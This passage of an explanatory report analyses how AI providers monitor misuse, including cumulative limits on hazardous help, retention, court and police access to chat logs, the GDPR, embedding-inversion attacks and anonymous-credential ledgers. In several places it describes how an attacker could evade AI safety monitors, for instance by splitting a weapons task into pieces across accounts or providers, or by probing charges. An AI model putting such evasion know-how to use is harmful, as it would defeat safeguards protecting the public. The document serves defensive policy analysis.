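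The next day, an Anthropic employee appeared to confirm reports that the company would move its monitoring onto customers' infrastructure, according to The Stack. Anthropic announced the system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. It lets customers keep the stored activity in their own cloud account and sends warnings to their own staff.

Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of this activity for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs that someone has stolen an employee's login. Customers can separately opt for their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing and moving the data.

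In November the 30-day minimum was still the default for all six models, although Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, described the change as a reversal. Anthropic let eligible customers use the three Fable models, but not the Mythos models, with zero retention for their own internal applications. This was for a limited time, until they moved to the new system.

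In the meantime, Anthropic does not store those customers' conversations, so it cannot look for patterns across them. Its real-time classifiers and usage rules still apply to their traffic. If 30 days of history are as essential as Anthropic said in August, the temporary arrangement carries a real risk. Anthropic may have judged that large, known companies are unlikely attackers, and it can withdraw the arrangement if it finds misuse.

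### Enforcement across an account

Both companies also act against accounts and organisations, and OpenAI describes its measures in some detail. Four of them depend on more than one request:

| What triggers the measure | Whom it affects | What happens | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| repeated high-risk requests to GPT-5 | the organisation | an error and a warning email, then loss of access if the requests continue, usually for more than seven days | no fixed end |
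| risky biology or chemistry activity | one end user of an app | a block on all future GPT-5 requests | OpenAI can't currently lift it |
| suspicious cybersecurity activity above "defined thresholds" | one end user, or the organisation if the app doesn't identify its users | loss of access to the models concerned | after a temporary period |
| a high volume of recent risky biology or cybersecurity requests | the account | extra checks on every request | when recent activity no longer meets the criteria |

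The first two measures concern GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The third appears in documentation from autumn 2026 and applies to organisations without zero data retention. OpenAI introduced the fourth with GPT-5.6 in mid-2026.

OpenAI warns an organisation and gives the organisation's developers a seven-day grace period to find the user responsible. This is sensible when one of a business's thousands of customers misbehaves, but somebody collecting ten pieces of information could finish within the week.

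OpenAI says that it cannot unblock an individual end user's identifier, so a chemist blocked by mistake could return only under a new one. But OpenAI also asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, and a developer who does so locks the chemist out permanently.

An app can send OpenAI a string for each user, called a safety identifier. It replaced an older field called "user", which had the same purpose. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends the identifier for products with individual users but doesn't require it.

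The last measure in the table comes closest to a cumulative limit. OpenAI uses an account's recent history across ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, so risky requests in one product can lead to extra checks in the other. The checks then apply to every request, including harmless ones, and new risky activity can make them last longer.

OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explained in July 2026 that during an extra check, a response may take longer and then continue as usual, or the product may withhold it. A notice about a check doesn't by itself mean that the user has broken a rule. An extra check is much milder than a ban for a user flagged by mistake, so OpenAI can trigger checks more often.

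But the system counts requests that look risky, not how much help the user has received. Suppose the classifier flags only two of the ten pieces. Someone who collects all ten adds two requests to the count, while a security tester doing legitimate work might add 50 in an afternoon and would therefore get the extra checks.

OpenAI's safety summaries carry forward the content of earlier conversations rather than a count, but in May 2026 they didn't yet cover cyberattacks. For business customers, OpenAI wants Private Safety Processing to connect related requests across conversations. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. As of August 2026, OpenAI had not designed the system for consumer plans.

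### Vetting users in advance

Some companies check who a customer is before giving access to a model. In April 2025, OpenAI planned to require a government-issued ID from organisations that wanted to use certain future models, according to Gülen's *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* (2025). OpenAI now requires customers of GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model, to list the network addresses they will send requests from. Anthropic restricts its Mythos models to approved partners. In September 2026, these partners worked in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

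Vetting could make a cumulative limit much stronger by reducing the number of accounts one person can open. An ID check does this only if the company also limits how many organisations can use the same ID. The check also identifies the organisation rather than each employee, so the company would still need safety identifiers to count each person's requests.

So far, companies have used vetting mainly to give trusted customers more access. Mythos doesn't have all of Fable's safeguards, and its users have good reasons to ask dangerous questions. A cap of three pieces of information would be pointless for a laboratory that needs all ten to do its work. The company decides once whether to trust such customers, then monitors them to find out if it was wrong.

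### No published limit on hazardous help

None of these policies sets a numerical limit on the total hazardous information a user may receive. OpenAI's "high volume" and "defined thresholds" presumably refer to numbers inside its systems, but they describe suspicious activity, which leads to extra checks or suspensions. OpenAI has a good reason not to publish these numbers, and would have the same reason not to publish a cumulative limit, since an attacker who knew the number could stop just below it.

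A provider could build a simple 30-day cumulative limit for consumer accounts from what it already has. ChatGPT and Claude users sign in, and the companies keep even deleted and temporary chats for about 30 days. Their policies don't include a way to decide how much each answer counts toward the limit, or a rule for refusing further answers once the total is too high.

A budget covering more than a month would need a separate running total, because most of the text is gone by then unless the user saves it. The provider would first have to change what it tells users about deletion, because users told that a chat disappears within 30 days wouldn't expect a hazard total to be kept for years.

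If a business customer's data stays in its own cloud, the customer can stop an employee who gets too close to the cap and can also detect a stolen login. This arrangement is weak when the customer is the attacker, because the attacker then controls the storage and receives the warnings. OpenAI's version is somewhat better because OpenAI also learns the category and severity of each alert and can act on them.

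Even if every company kept perfect records, each would count only its own answers. Someone who split the ten pieces among Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot would have four separate caps, as they would with four accounts at one company. None of the policies describes a way for the companies to combine their totals.

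## The privacy cost of keeping query histories

A cumulative limit requires a service to store each person's requests together, and the combined record is far more revealing than the separate conversations. Suppose someone in a town of 10,000 people asks a chatbot about local bus times, then for help marking a class's homework, and then about the side effects of an HIV drug, each in a separate conversation. If one resident in 50 teaches and one in 200 takes the drug, the town has 200 teachers and 50 people on the drug, but probably only one person who fits both descriptions. Anyone who has the record and identifies that person also learns what else they asked.

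### What a history gives away

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) measured how much a language model can infer about people who don't describe themselves. Volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated their complete ChatGPT histories and stated their age, gender and country. About 34.5% of their 1.24 million messages contained personal information, most often about work or education.

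The researchers then removed every message that their filter flagged for stating the user's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They gave the remaining histories of 1,057 users to Llama 3.3 70B, a model anyone can download, and had it guess three traits. It first read 5% of each history, then 10%, and so on to the end. The scores below are averages of each group's F1, weighted by the size of the group:

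| Trait | Always guessing the largest group | Simple statistical model | Llama 3.3 70B | Median share of history needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 5% |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 5% |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 70% |

The model inferred country and gender so early that deleting most of the history would barely protect them. Deletion would protect age better, because the model usually needed months of conversations to settle on the right bracket. The last column covers only users whose trait the model eventually got right, and some of those traits were easy to infer. For example, the model could identify most Brazilians because they wrote in Portuguese.

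The model also made systematic mistakes. It mistook 165 of the 360 women for men, often because they asked technical questions, and it didn't correctly identify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over. A wrong guess can also hurt someone if an investigator or an employer relies on it.

For 212 of the Indian users, the model also guessed education (0.78), religion (0.71) and voting preference (0.52). But guessing "Hindu" for everyone would also score 0.71 on religion if 80% of these users were Hindu, as in India as a whole. The evidence that chat logs reveal people's beliefs is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they reveal country or gender.

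Health information takes less inference because people discuss it directly. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) had a language model classify 179,057 conversations from the same donation project. About 21% contained personal health information, and 3.6% carried a high privacy risk, for instance because they named a hospital or a stigmatised condition. The median user had 75 conversations, which at the average rate would include two or three high-risk ones. A single clue to the user's identity anywhere in the history can link all of them to that person.

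Storing summaries instead of the full text doesn't necessarily reduce the privacy risk. Zaman and Hoque also examined 7,051 entries that ChatGPT's memory feature had saved about these users. The share of high-risk entries was again 3.6%, and ChatGPT had saved 95% of all entries without the user asking. A hazard ledger doesn't need to contain someone's diagnosis, but one built from written summaries could easily include it.

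Identifying a user by name is harder than inferring their traits, but it is sometimes possible. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), an AI agent searched the web for the owner of some masked ChatGPT logs. It narrowed the candidates by location and affiliation, then by research topic, then by publications, and finally matched events in the chats to a public career history. It correctly named one member of the researchers' own group. This shows the method can work, but we can't estimate how often from this case, because the group had at most 12 possible users and academics have unusually extensive public records.

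### Court orders to keep and disclose chats

In the copyright case that the New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, judges have barred the company from deleting conversations and made it hand some over. The preservation order dates from 13 May 2025 (Gülen, 2025, *NYT lawsuit forces OpenAI to keep 20M ChatGPT chats*). It covered even temporary chats and requests from developers' programs, according to an opinion piece in The Hill. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it on 26 June, including for chats that users had marked for deletion (Rubenfeld and Whitford, 2025, *OpenAI must continue retaining ChatGPT conversation logs, US judge affirms*).

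According to TechRound, an order that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang signed on 9 October 2025 ended the duty to keep new data as of 26 September. For four months, users could not count on deleted chats disappearing. In Tech Policy Press' *For Survivors Using Chatbots, Delete Doesn't Always Mean Deleted*, a project that supports victims of domestic violence objected that the earlier preservation order forced OpenAI to store material people had tried to erase.

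In a separate dispute over disclosure, the publishers first asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and on 2 December refused to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). The chats date from December 2022 to November 2024 and exclude business and developer customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

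OpenAI argued that 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025). If so, about 2,000 of the 20 million chats were relevant. The judges disagreed with OpenAI about what counts as relevant, because ordinary chats can show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with newspapers.

Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* that Stein called users' privacy interests "sincere" but thought three safeguards were enough: the small sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting what the parties may do with the data. Stein also noted that users had given OpenAI their messages voluntarily.

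Zaman and Garimella's results cast some doubt on the second safeguard. The first is stronger than it may seem, because a random sample breaks up people's histories. By Lee's figures, the sample contains at most 0.5% of OpenAI's logs, so a user with 75 conversations would probably have at most one in it. A hazard ledger would lack this protection because it keeps each person's records together.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July, the publishers asked her court to punish OpenAI for deleting logs, according to Moreno's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* (2026). In August, Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026) reported that OpenAI denied violating the preservation order. By 2 November, the publishers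 were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright question, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

In this case, OpenAI had stored the chats for one reason and the publishers wanted them for another, and neither was looking for dangerous users. Smaller lawsuits could lead to similar demands. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) published instructions for lawyers who want a user's data in a civil case, and said it would notify the user first where the law allows.

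### Police requests

Government requests for the content of chats are still rare but increasing quickly. OpenAI received 13 in the second half of 2024. In the second half of 2025, it received 75 and disclosed data in 62 of those cases, affecting 84 accounts. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 for the first half of 2026, along with 620 requests for other data, such as account details. Anthropic received two content requests in the second half of 2025, covering eight accounts.

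ChatGPT had about 800 million users in late 2025, so 84 accounts is roughly one in ten million, and the risk for most people is tiny. But content requests to OpenAI grew elevenfold in 18 months, and the police would probably be more interested in a record of hazardous questions than in an average chat history.

US investigators asked OpenAI to identify a person from his ChatGPT prompts, in what was then the first known federal warrant of its kind. According to Stanford CIS (2025), a centre for internet law, an undercover agent had been chatting with the administrator of websites carrying child abuse material. The administrator mentioned some of his prompts, and the agent used them to look for his account. The prompts seemed unrelated to the alleged crimes, according to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*. The stored record helped in a serious investigation, but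 it was available because OpenAI keeps harmless conversations too.

Investigators more often start with a known suspect, as the FBI did when it served a warrant on xAI for someone's conversations with its chatbot Grok, according to Stanford CIS (2026). Bystanders are at greater risk when investigators start with a phrase and ask search engines to identify everyone who typed it, using what EFF, a digital rights group, describes as "keyword" warrants. Courts have begun to rule that such broad demands are unconstitutional. With a hazard ledger, an investigator could ask for everyone who has received at least two pieces of a certain task, and the company could produce the list in seconds. Some people on it might be attackers, but most would probably be students and professionals.

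A police request can also keep data past the retention window. Anthropic says US agencies can have it preserve an account's data for 90 days while they seek a warrant, and it received seven preservation requests in the second half of 2025. OpenAI's (2025) policy for government agencies lets it disclose data without a court order if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. A query history close to the limit for a weapons task might create that belief, rightly or wrongly.

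### Breaches and insiders

Stored chats can also leak by accident. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a database open to anyone on the internet. It contained more than a million log entries, some with the text of users' chats. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it. A stolen hazard ledger would contain less data than full chat logs but would be easier to use for blackmail, because it is already sorted by user and topic.

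Employees with access to query histories can misuse them without breaking in. In 2022, a US jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. He had looked up private account details of a critic of the Saudi government. Logging access and limiting it to approved reviewers, as Anthropic promises to do for the data it retains, make such spying harder, but these safeguards depend on the company to check the logs.

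A company can also find new uses for its data without breaking any rules. The publishers suing OpenAI say that one of its engineers revealed an internal collection of about 78 million anonymised conversations. *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026) reports that OpenAI allegedly used the collection to measure how much ChatGPT infringed copyright. Few of the people who wrote those messages would have expected this use, though it may have been sensible.

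### Whether people ask less

The best-known evidence comes from 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic US intelligence collected. US searches for terms that might interest the government, such as "dirty bomb", then fell by about 5%, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. People in other countries also searched less for personally sensitive terms such as "eating disorder", one of the study's authors explains in Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*. Her data couldn't show what these people did instead, but some may have switched to DuckDuckGo, a privacy-focused search engine that gained traffic at the same time.

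Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on 827 Swiss internet users in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*. Over six weeks, they contacted each person 19 times and randomly decided each time whether to show an account of how companies or governments track people online. When people had just seen more about tracking than usual, they felt less comfortable searching for information, giving opinions and disclosing personal details. But people who saw more of these accounts overall were not reliably less comfortable than others, so the effect may wear off. The experiment measured comfort, not what people typed.

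Festic and colleagues list several earlier studies that found self-censorship and a few that didn't, such as an experiment with 500 mostly female Austrian students whose behaviour didn't change significantly.

Most of the evidence on chatbots is self-reported. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), some LGBTQ+ participants withheld their identity or health details from chatbots because they feared the data could reach people who would misuse it. Others saw a chatbot as a refuge from human judgement. Nine participants in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) worried that the government might see their questions about reproductive health, including abortion. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026), Christakis argues that uncertainty about confidentiality makes some users censor themselves and others disclose too much.

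"Dirty bomb" is the kind of topic a hazard ledger would track, and nearly everyone who searched for it in 2013 was presumably just curious. If an announced ledger also deterred 5% of legitimate questions on such topics, it would suppress many more than a filter that blocks 0.2% of them. The benign denial rate wouldn't include the deterred questions, because nobody asked them. The ledger might also deter attackers, which is a real benefit, but the service couldn't distinguish them from the legitimate users it deterred.

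### A deletion request under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies that offer services to people in the EU, wherever the companies are based. Suppose a pharmacist in Lyon has received two of the three pieces of information her limit allows for a task involving poisons. She needed both for work. She then asks the service to delete her entire history, which also includes messages about her divorce. Someone planning a poisoning could send the same request, hoping to reset the limit.

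Under the purpose limitation rule, a company must state why it collects data and may not reuse the data for an incompatible purpose. If the service told the pharmacist that it checks chats for abuse, it can argue that counting hazardous answers is part of that, but telling her about the limit explicitly would be much safer. The service could not then use her total to target advertising or share it with an insurer.

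Data minimisation means keeping only what the purpose requires. Enforcing the limit requires a record of the two pieces but not the messages about her divorce. The service can also justify keeping the text of the two answers while she can still dispute counting them against her limit.

The GDPR sets no fixed storage period, but the company must be able to justify the one it chooses. With a 30-day window, the company should delete the two entries after 30 days because they have no further use. To keep a permanent ledger, it would have to argue that two answers from 2026 still matter in 2036. That is plausible for chemistry, but the same argument would also justify keeping every entry wrongly counted against a user for ten years.

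The service also needs a legal basis, most likely "legitimate interests". To rely on it, the service has to name a lawful interest and show that it needs the data to pursue that interest and that the user's interests don't outweigh it. Preventing a poisoning is clearly a legitimate interest, and fraud prevention counts as one under the GDPR. Showing need is harder, because the ledger isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would work about as well.

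Legitimate interests are not enough to justify keeping data about health, religion, political opinions or sex life. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this stricter protection also covers information that reveals such things indirectly. If the pharmacist's two questions suggested that she was suicidal, the service would need her explicit consent or a specific law that allows the record. Consent wouldn't work for enforcing a limit, because she could withdraw it whenever she reached the limit.

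Her right to erasure applies if the service no longer needs the data for its purpose, or if she objects and the service has no overriding reason to keep it. The service should delete the rest of her history. It can argue that it still needs the two entries, but if she objects, it must show compelling grounds for keeping them. That argument is reasonable for someone one piece short of the cap but fails for someone who has received no pieces.

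The right to erasure has exceptions for legal claims and for duties under EU or national law, among others, but no general exception for safety. A company ordered by a New York court to keep data would have to rely on the exception for legal claims, because such an order is not a duty under EU law.

Deletion requests are easier to handle if the ledger keeps entries only briefly. The service must respond without undue delay and normally within a month, and by then the entries in a 30-day ledger have nearly expired. Staff might also be able to manage the number of difficult cases. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 751,976 deletion requests worldwide in 2024. If one in 1,000 came from a user with anything in a hazard ledger, staff would have to assess about 750 cases a year.

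The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. Refusing one answer probably doesn't count, but locking a pharmacist out of a tool she needs for work might. The service would then need one of a few permitted grounds, such as the decision being necessary for its contract with her, and she could usually demand that a person review it.

The Court of Justice strengthened this right in February 2025, in a case about a woman in Austria who couldn't get a phone contract because of an automated credit check. It ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how her data had led to the result. If the company considers the details a trade secret, it has to give them to the regulator or the court, which decides how much she may see. A service worried that an explanation would show attackers how its counting works could also try submitting the details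 to the regulator or court, but it couldn't simply refuse to explain.

In September 2025, the same court ruled that data without names may not be personal data for a recipient who can't identify anyone, but remains personal data for a company that can. The GDPR therefore still applies if the service stores the pharmacist's total under a scrambled phone number, since it has to be able to match the total to her when she comes back.

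The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 that would have let companies rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The proposal also gave people an unconditional right to object. If that right covered safety records, anyone could have their query history deleted on request.

Under the existing rules, the best answer to the pharmacist is probably to delete the conversations, keep the two entries until the window ends, tell her so, and offer a human review. A regulator could still object, particularly if the entries revealed something about her health.

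### Whether it is worth the cost

Supporters of short retention can point out that most services already keep chats for about 30 days. Adding a count to those records reduces users' privacy only a little more, and it might prevent an attack that kills thousands. Banks in the EU have to keep records on all their customers for years to help catch a small number of money launderers. If software does the counting and people look only at serious cases, almost nobody's messages will ever be read by a person.

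Opponents can point to the New York Times case, in which chats stored for other purposes became evidence. EFF argues that the police and private litigants will eventually ask for data from any company that stores a lot of it. A careful attacker can also open a second account or switch to another company, while everyone else's history is still kept. Users don't seem to be reassured when their data serves a good cause. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), a survey of 300 US ChatGPT users, 82% considered chat data sensitive. Telling them that the data would help fight terrorism made no significant difference to how they judged its use.

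The EU's Court of Justice has considered a similar question about phone records. In 2014, it struck down an EU law that made telecom companies store data about everyone's calls for six months to two years. In 2020, it accepted such storage for a limited period if a country faces a serious and genuine threat to national security. These rulings restrict governments rather than companies that choose to keep data, but they suggest that a court would look closely at how severe the threat is and how long the storage lasts.

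Much of the disagreement comes down to two unknown numbers, how many attackers the service catches only because it links conversations, and how many innocent people it flags in the process. Let N be the number of innocent users, f the extra share of them that the linked record wrongly flags, A the number of attackers, and d the extra share of attackers it catches. Then:

innocent people flagged per extra attacker caught = (N × f) / (A × d)

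Say a service has 100 million users and 100 attackers. In Isak and Dressman's tests, Magnet's recall was about 30 percentage points higher than that of a monitor without memory, so take d as 30%. Attackers who use several accounts might push it down to 3%:

| Extra attackers caught | Innocent people flagged per extra attacker if f = 0.1% | If f = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 100 | 3,333 | 33 |
| 3 of 100 | 33,333 | 333 |

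Investigating 33 people to catch one would-be poisoner seems reasonable to me only if investigating means a reviewer reads a few messages. Investigating 33,333 seems excessive even then. If a flag locks people out of their accounts, the acceptable number is much lower.

A company could estimate much of this from chats it already holds. It could run both kinds of monitor on the same 30 days of traffic, have reviewers check the users whom only the linked-record monitor flagged, and note how far back the evidence went in each confirmed case. If a week of history were nearly always enough, keeping a month would be hard to defend. When Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule, it justified the rule by citing types of attack, not a count like this.

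There should be enough cases of stolen passwords and ransomware to settle the question. Mass-casualty attacks are so rare that a company might find none in a year even with a perfect monitor, and that result would still be statistically compatible with a true average of up to three a year. The company could then measure how many innocent people the ledger affects, but not how many lives it saves. Whether to keep the ledger would depend on how much privacy people are willing to give up to guard against an attack that may never happen.

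## Ledgers that reveal less about the user

A service has several options between keeping everyone's conversations and keeping nothing. It can store data derived from the text instead of the text itself, let users hold their own balances, keep the ledger in hardware that its own staff can't read, or look for patterns across all users without tracking any of them. Each option protects privacy but can't do everything a full ledger can.

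### Hashes and counts

A service could hash each request and delete the text. Someone who stole the hashes could still hash likely questions and look for matches. Mixing a secret number into every hash, as Blacklight does when it fingerprints pictures, stops outsiders from doing this. But the provider still has the secret number, so its staff can check a guess, and a court could order them to.

Hashes are also poorly suited to tracking cumulative limits. Changing one word changes the whole hash, so the service would recognise only word-for-word repeats, and it can't tell from a hash how hazardous an answer was. It therefore has to work out how much each answer counts toward the limit before deleting the text, and store the result as a count or a capability list.

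If the service deletes an answer after counting it against a user's limit, the user has no text to cite when appealing a mistake. The service could keep a 32-byte hash of the answer in the ledger entry. A user who saved the answer could then submit it with an appeal, and the service could use the hash to confirm that it is the answer it counted. This only helps people who save their conversations, which those who choose temporary chats probably don't do.

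### Recovering text from embeddings

An embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, is more useful than a hash because it lets a service link similar requests, as TwinGate and the cluster-based monitor do. A service that keeps the embeddings but deletes the text might believe that it has deleted the conversations.

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that short texts can often be recovered word for word from their embeddings. They trained one model to guess a text from its embedding and another to correct the guess. The program computes each guess's embedding, and the second model uses the difference from the original embedding to revise the guess. The first guess was almost never exactly right, but after 50 rounds, with several candidates kept in each round, the program recovered 92% of short Wikipedia passages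 word for word. Each passage had 32 tokens (words or parts of words).

Longer texts are harder to recover from embeddings. With an OpenAI embedding model, exact recovery fell from 61% for passages of about 32 tokens to 8% for passages of about 81. But partial recovery can still identify a patient. Morris and colleagues tested the first 32 tokens of clinical notes with fake names inserted, and recovered 26% of the excerpts exactly but 89% of the full names.

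Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, repeated the attack on newer commercial models. They used texts of 60 to 80 characters, about the length of a simple question to a chatbot, and counted a text as recovered if it matched apart from capital letters and stray spaces:

| Embedding model | General instructions recovered | Health-related instructions recovered |
|---|---|---|
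| GTR-base, an older open model | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 18.5% | 31.6% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 24.5% | 47.4% |

The experiments used only five rounds of correction and one candidate per round, so an attacker who used more of either might recover more. Health questions may have been easier to recover because many start with the same phrases, such as "What are the symptoms of". Training the two attack models for OpenAI's embeddings took about 62 hours on five graphics cards, which a criminal group could easily afford.

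*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes a method that recovers the main meaning of a text from any text embedding, without a model trained specially for that embedding. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), the known reconstruction attacks all require either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings. A provider that keeps its embedding model private therefore makes it harder for a thief who has only the embeddings to reconstruct the text. This doesn't protect against the provider's own staff, who have the model too.

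Adding random noise to the embeddings can make the text harder to reconstruct, but a service shouldn't rely on noise alone. In 2023, a small amount cut Morris and colleagues' reconstruction score to 13% of its original value while making searches only 2% worse. However, *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack that learns to remove the noise before reconstructing the text.

Embeddings are therefore not anonymous, and a service should protect and delete them as it would the conversations. They can help the service work out which requests belong to one task, but they don't contain a total, so it needs a separate record to enforce a limit.

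### Tokens that nobody can trace

A different approach is to let the user hold the balance. The idea comes from electronic cash, which cryptographers developed in the 1980s so that a bank could issue digital coins without being able to see where people spent them. The main tool is the blind signature. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains how it works in Privacy Pass, an internet standard for anonymous tokens:

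1. The user's device picks a long random number and disguises it.
2. The issuer signs the disguised number without seeing the original.
3. The device removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number.
4. To spend the token, the device shows the number and the signature. The service checks that the signature is valid and that nobody has used the number before, then adds it to a list of used numbers.

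The issuer never saw the original number, so nobody can tell which user received that token. Suppose an AI service gives each person three tokens and requires one for each piece of a hazardous task. Someone who needs ten pieces can get only three, even though the service has no record of what anyone asked. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) reports that Apple already uses Privacy Pass to authenticate users of Private Cloud Compute, its AI service, and that the search company Kagi uses it for private searches.

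In k-times anonymous authentication, the user gets one credential that works k times instead of k separate tokens. In the classic version, someone who tries to use it more than k times reveals their identity. A newer, related scheme, the Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC), lets a device derive up to a fixed number of single-use tokens from one credential. This suits a website that wants to allow 100 visits an hour better than it suits a hazard budget, because queries use up different amounts of the budget and most use none.

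### Three requests on one credential

Schlesinger and Katz (2026), in *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, propose a credential that contains a balance. The service can subtract any amount without learning the balance before or after. They designed it for rate limits and prepaid access, but it could also carry a hazard budget.

Take a user with a balance of 3 who makes three requests, with charges of 1, 0 and 2. The first goes like this:

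1. The device sends the question. The model drafts an answer, and the service holds it back and sets the charge at 1.
2. The device reveals the credential's random number, A. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement is that the service signed this credential and that its balance is at least 1.
3. The service checks that A isn't on its list of used numbers, and adds it.
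4. The service releases the answer and signs a new credential. The new balance is the old one minus 1, and the device has picked a new random number, B, which the service can't see yet.

The other two requests repeat these steps with the latest credential:

| Request | Charge | What the device proves | Number added to the list | Balance afterwards, known only to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | balance is at least 1 | A | 2 |
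| 2 | 0 | balance is at least 0 | B | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | balance is at least 2 | C | 0 |

The service has only three unrelated random numbers and the three charges, so it can't tell whether one person made all the requests or three people made one each. If the user tries to reuse the first credential to get the 3 back, the service finds A on the list and refuses.

The proof works because a negative balance has no valid form. The device writes the remaining balance in binary, so 2 becomes 10. It then seals the digits so that it can't change them later, and proves that each one is a 0 or a 1. Two digits can only express 0 to 3. A user with a balance of 0 can't produce the proof for a charge of 1, because the remaining balance would be −1. They can still ask about train times, because the charge for that is 0.

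For this small budget, each proof takes up 704 bytes and the credential takes up 192. The service stores a 32-byte number for every request, which comes to 32 gigabytes a day for a billion requests. It can delete old numbers if credentials expire, but if it then issues new credentials with a full balance, the budget refills just as it does with a retention window. For a permanent limit, the service has to keep every number, so its storage grows forever.

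A service could save space by skipping these steps when the charge is zero. But running every request through them lets it block a user whose request looks abusive. The service can keep the credential and not issue a new one, without learning who the user is.

### Charging before or after the answer

In this example, the user sees the charge before accepting it. Someone who only wants to know which questions the service treats as hazardous could look at the charge and decline, and the service couldn't count how often they did so. The service can prevent this by deducting the largest possible charge in advance and returning the excess. Schlesinger and Katz's protocol allows such returns.

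Crapis and Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, base a whole payment system for AI services on this idea. Buterin is a co-founder of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform. A user deposits money once and then makes anonymous requests. For each one, the device proves that

(i + 1) × C_max ≤ D + R

where i is the number of earlier requests, C_max the most that one request can cost, D the deposit and R the sum of all refunds so far. They wrote this for money, but the same rule works for a hazard budget. With D = 3 and C_max = 2, the example becomes:

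| Request | (i + 1) × C_max | D + R before the request | Charge | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | not allowed | none |

The total is the same, but the fourth request fails even if it's about train times, because the user can't cover the largest possible charge. Someone with a balance of 1 has the same problem. Taking the charge in advance prevents free probing, but it also blocks every request from people who are near the cap.

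Crapis and Buterin also propose a penalty for using the same ticket for two requests. With each request, the device reveals one point on a secret line, y = k + a × x, where k is the user's secret key, a depends on the key and the ticket, and x is a hash of the request. Many lines pass through any one point, so a single request doesn't reveal k. A second request with the same ticket reveals another point on the same line, which lets the service calculate k and take the user's deposit.

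A second deposit covers requests that break the provider's rules, such as asking for instructions to build a weapon. The provider can destroy this deposit but not keep it, so it gains nothing from false accusations. The penalty applies only when a single request breaks the rules, so it wouldn't affect someone who collects the instructions in ten harmless-looking pieces.

The proposal is still rough. One commenter pointed out that in a revised version, the server could recognise an encrypted refund total it had signed earlier, and used this in a simulation to recover each user's whole chain of requests. Crapis then changed the design. A developer group built a demonstration without the anonymous rate limiting. Another commenter doubted the system had a market, since people who really want privacy can run a model on their own computer.

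Simple anonymous tokens are in everyday use, but hidden balances are much less mature. Schlesinger and Katz's proposal was an individual draft in February 2026, not an agreed standard. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026) specifies how to fit the proposal into Privacy Pass. Mozilla is working with Cloudflare, Google's Chrome team and others on a related system that lets websites raise or lower a visitor's hidden balance based on the visitor's behavior. Mozilla says that many details are still unsettled and that the system needs a thorough security analysis.

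### What anonymous credits can't do

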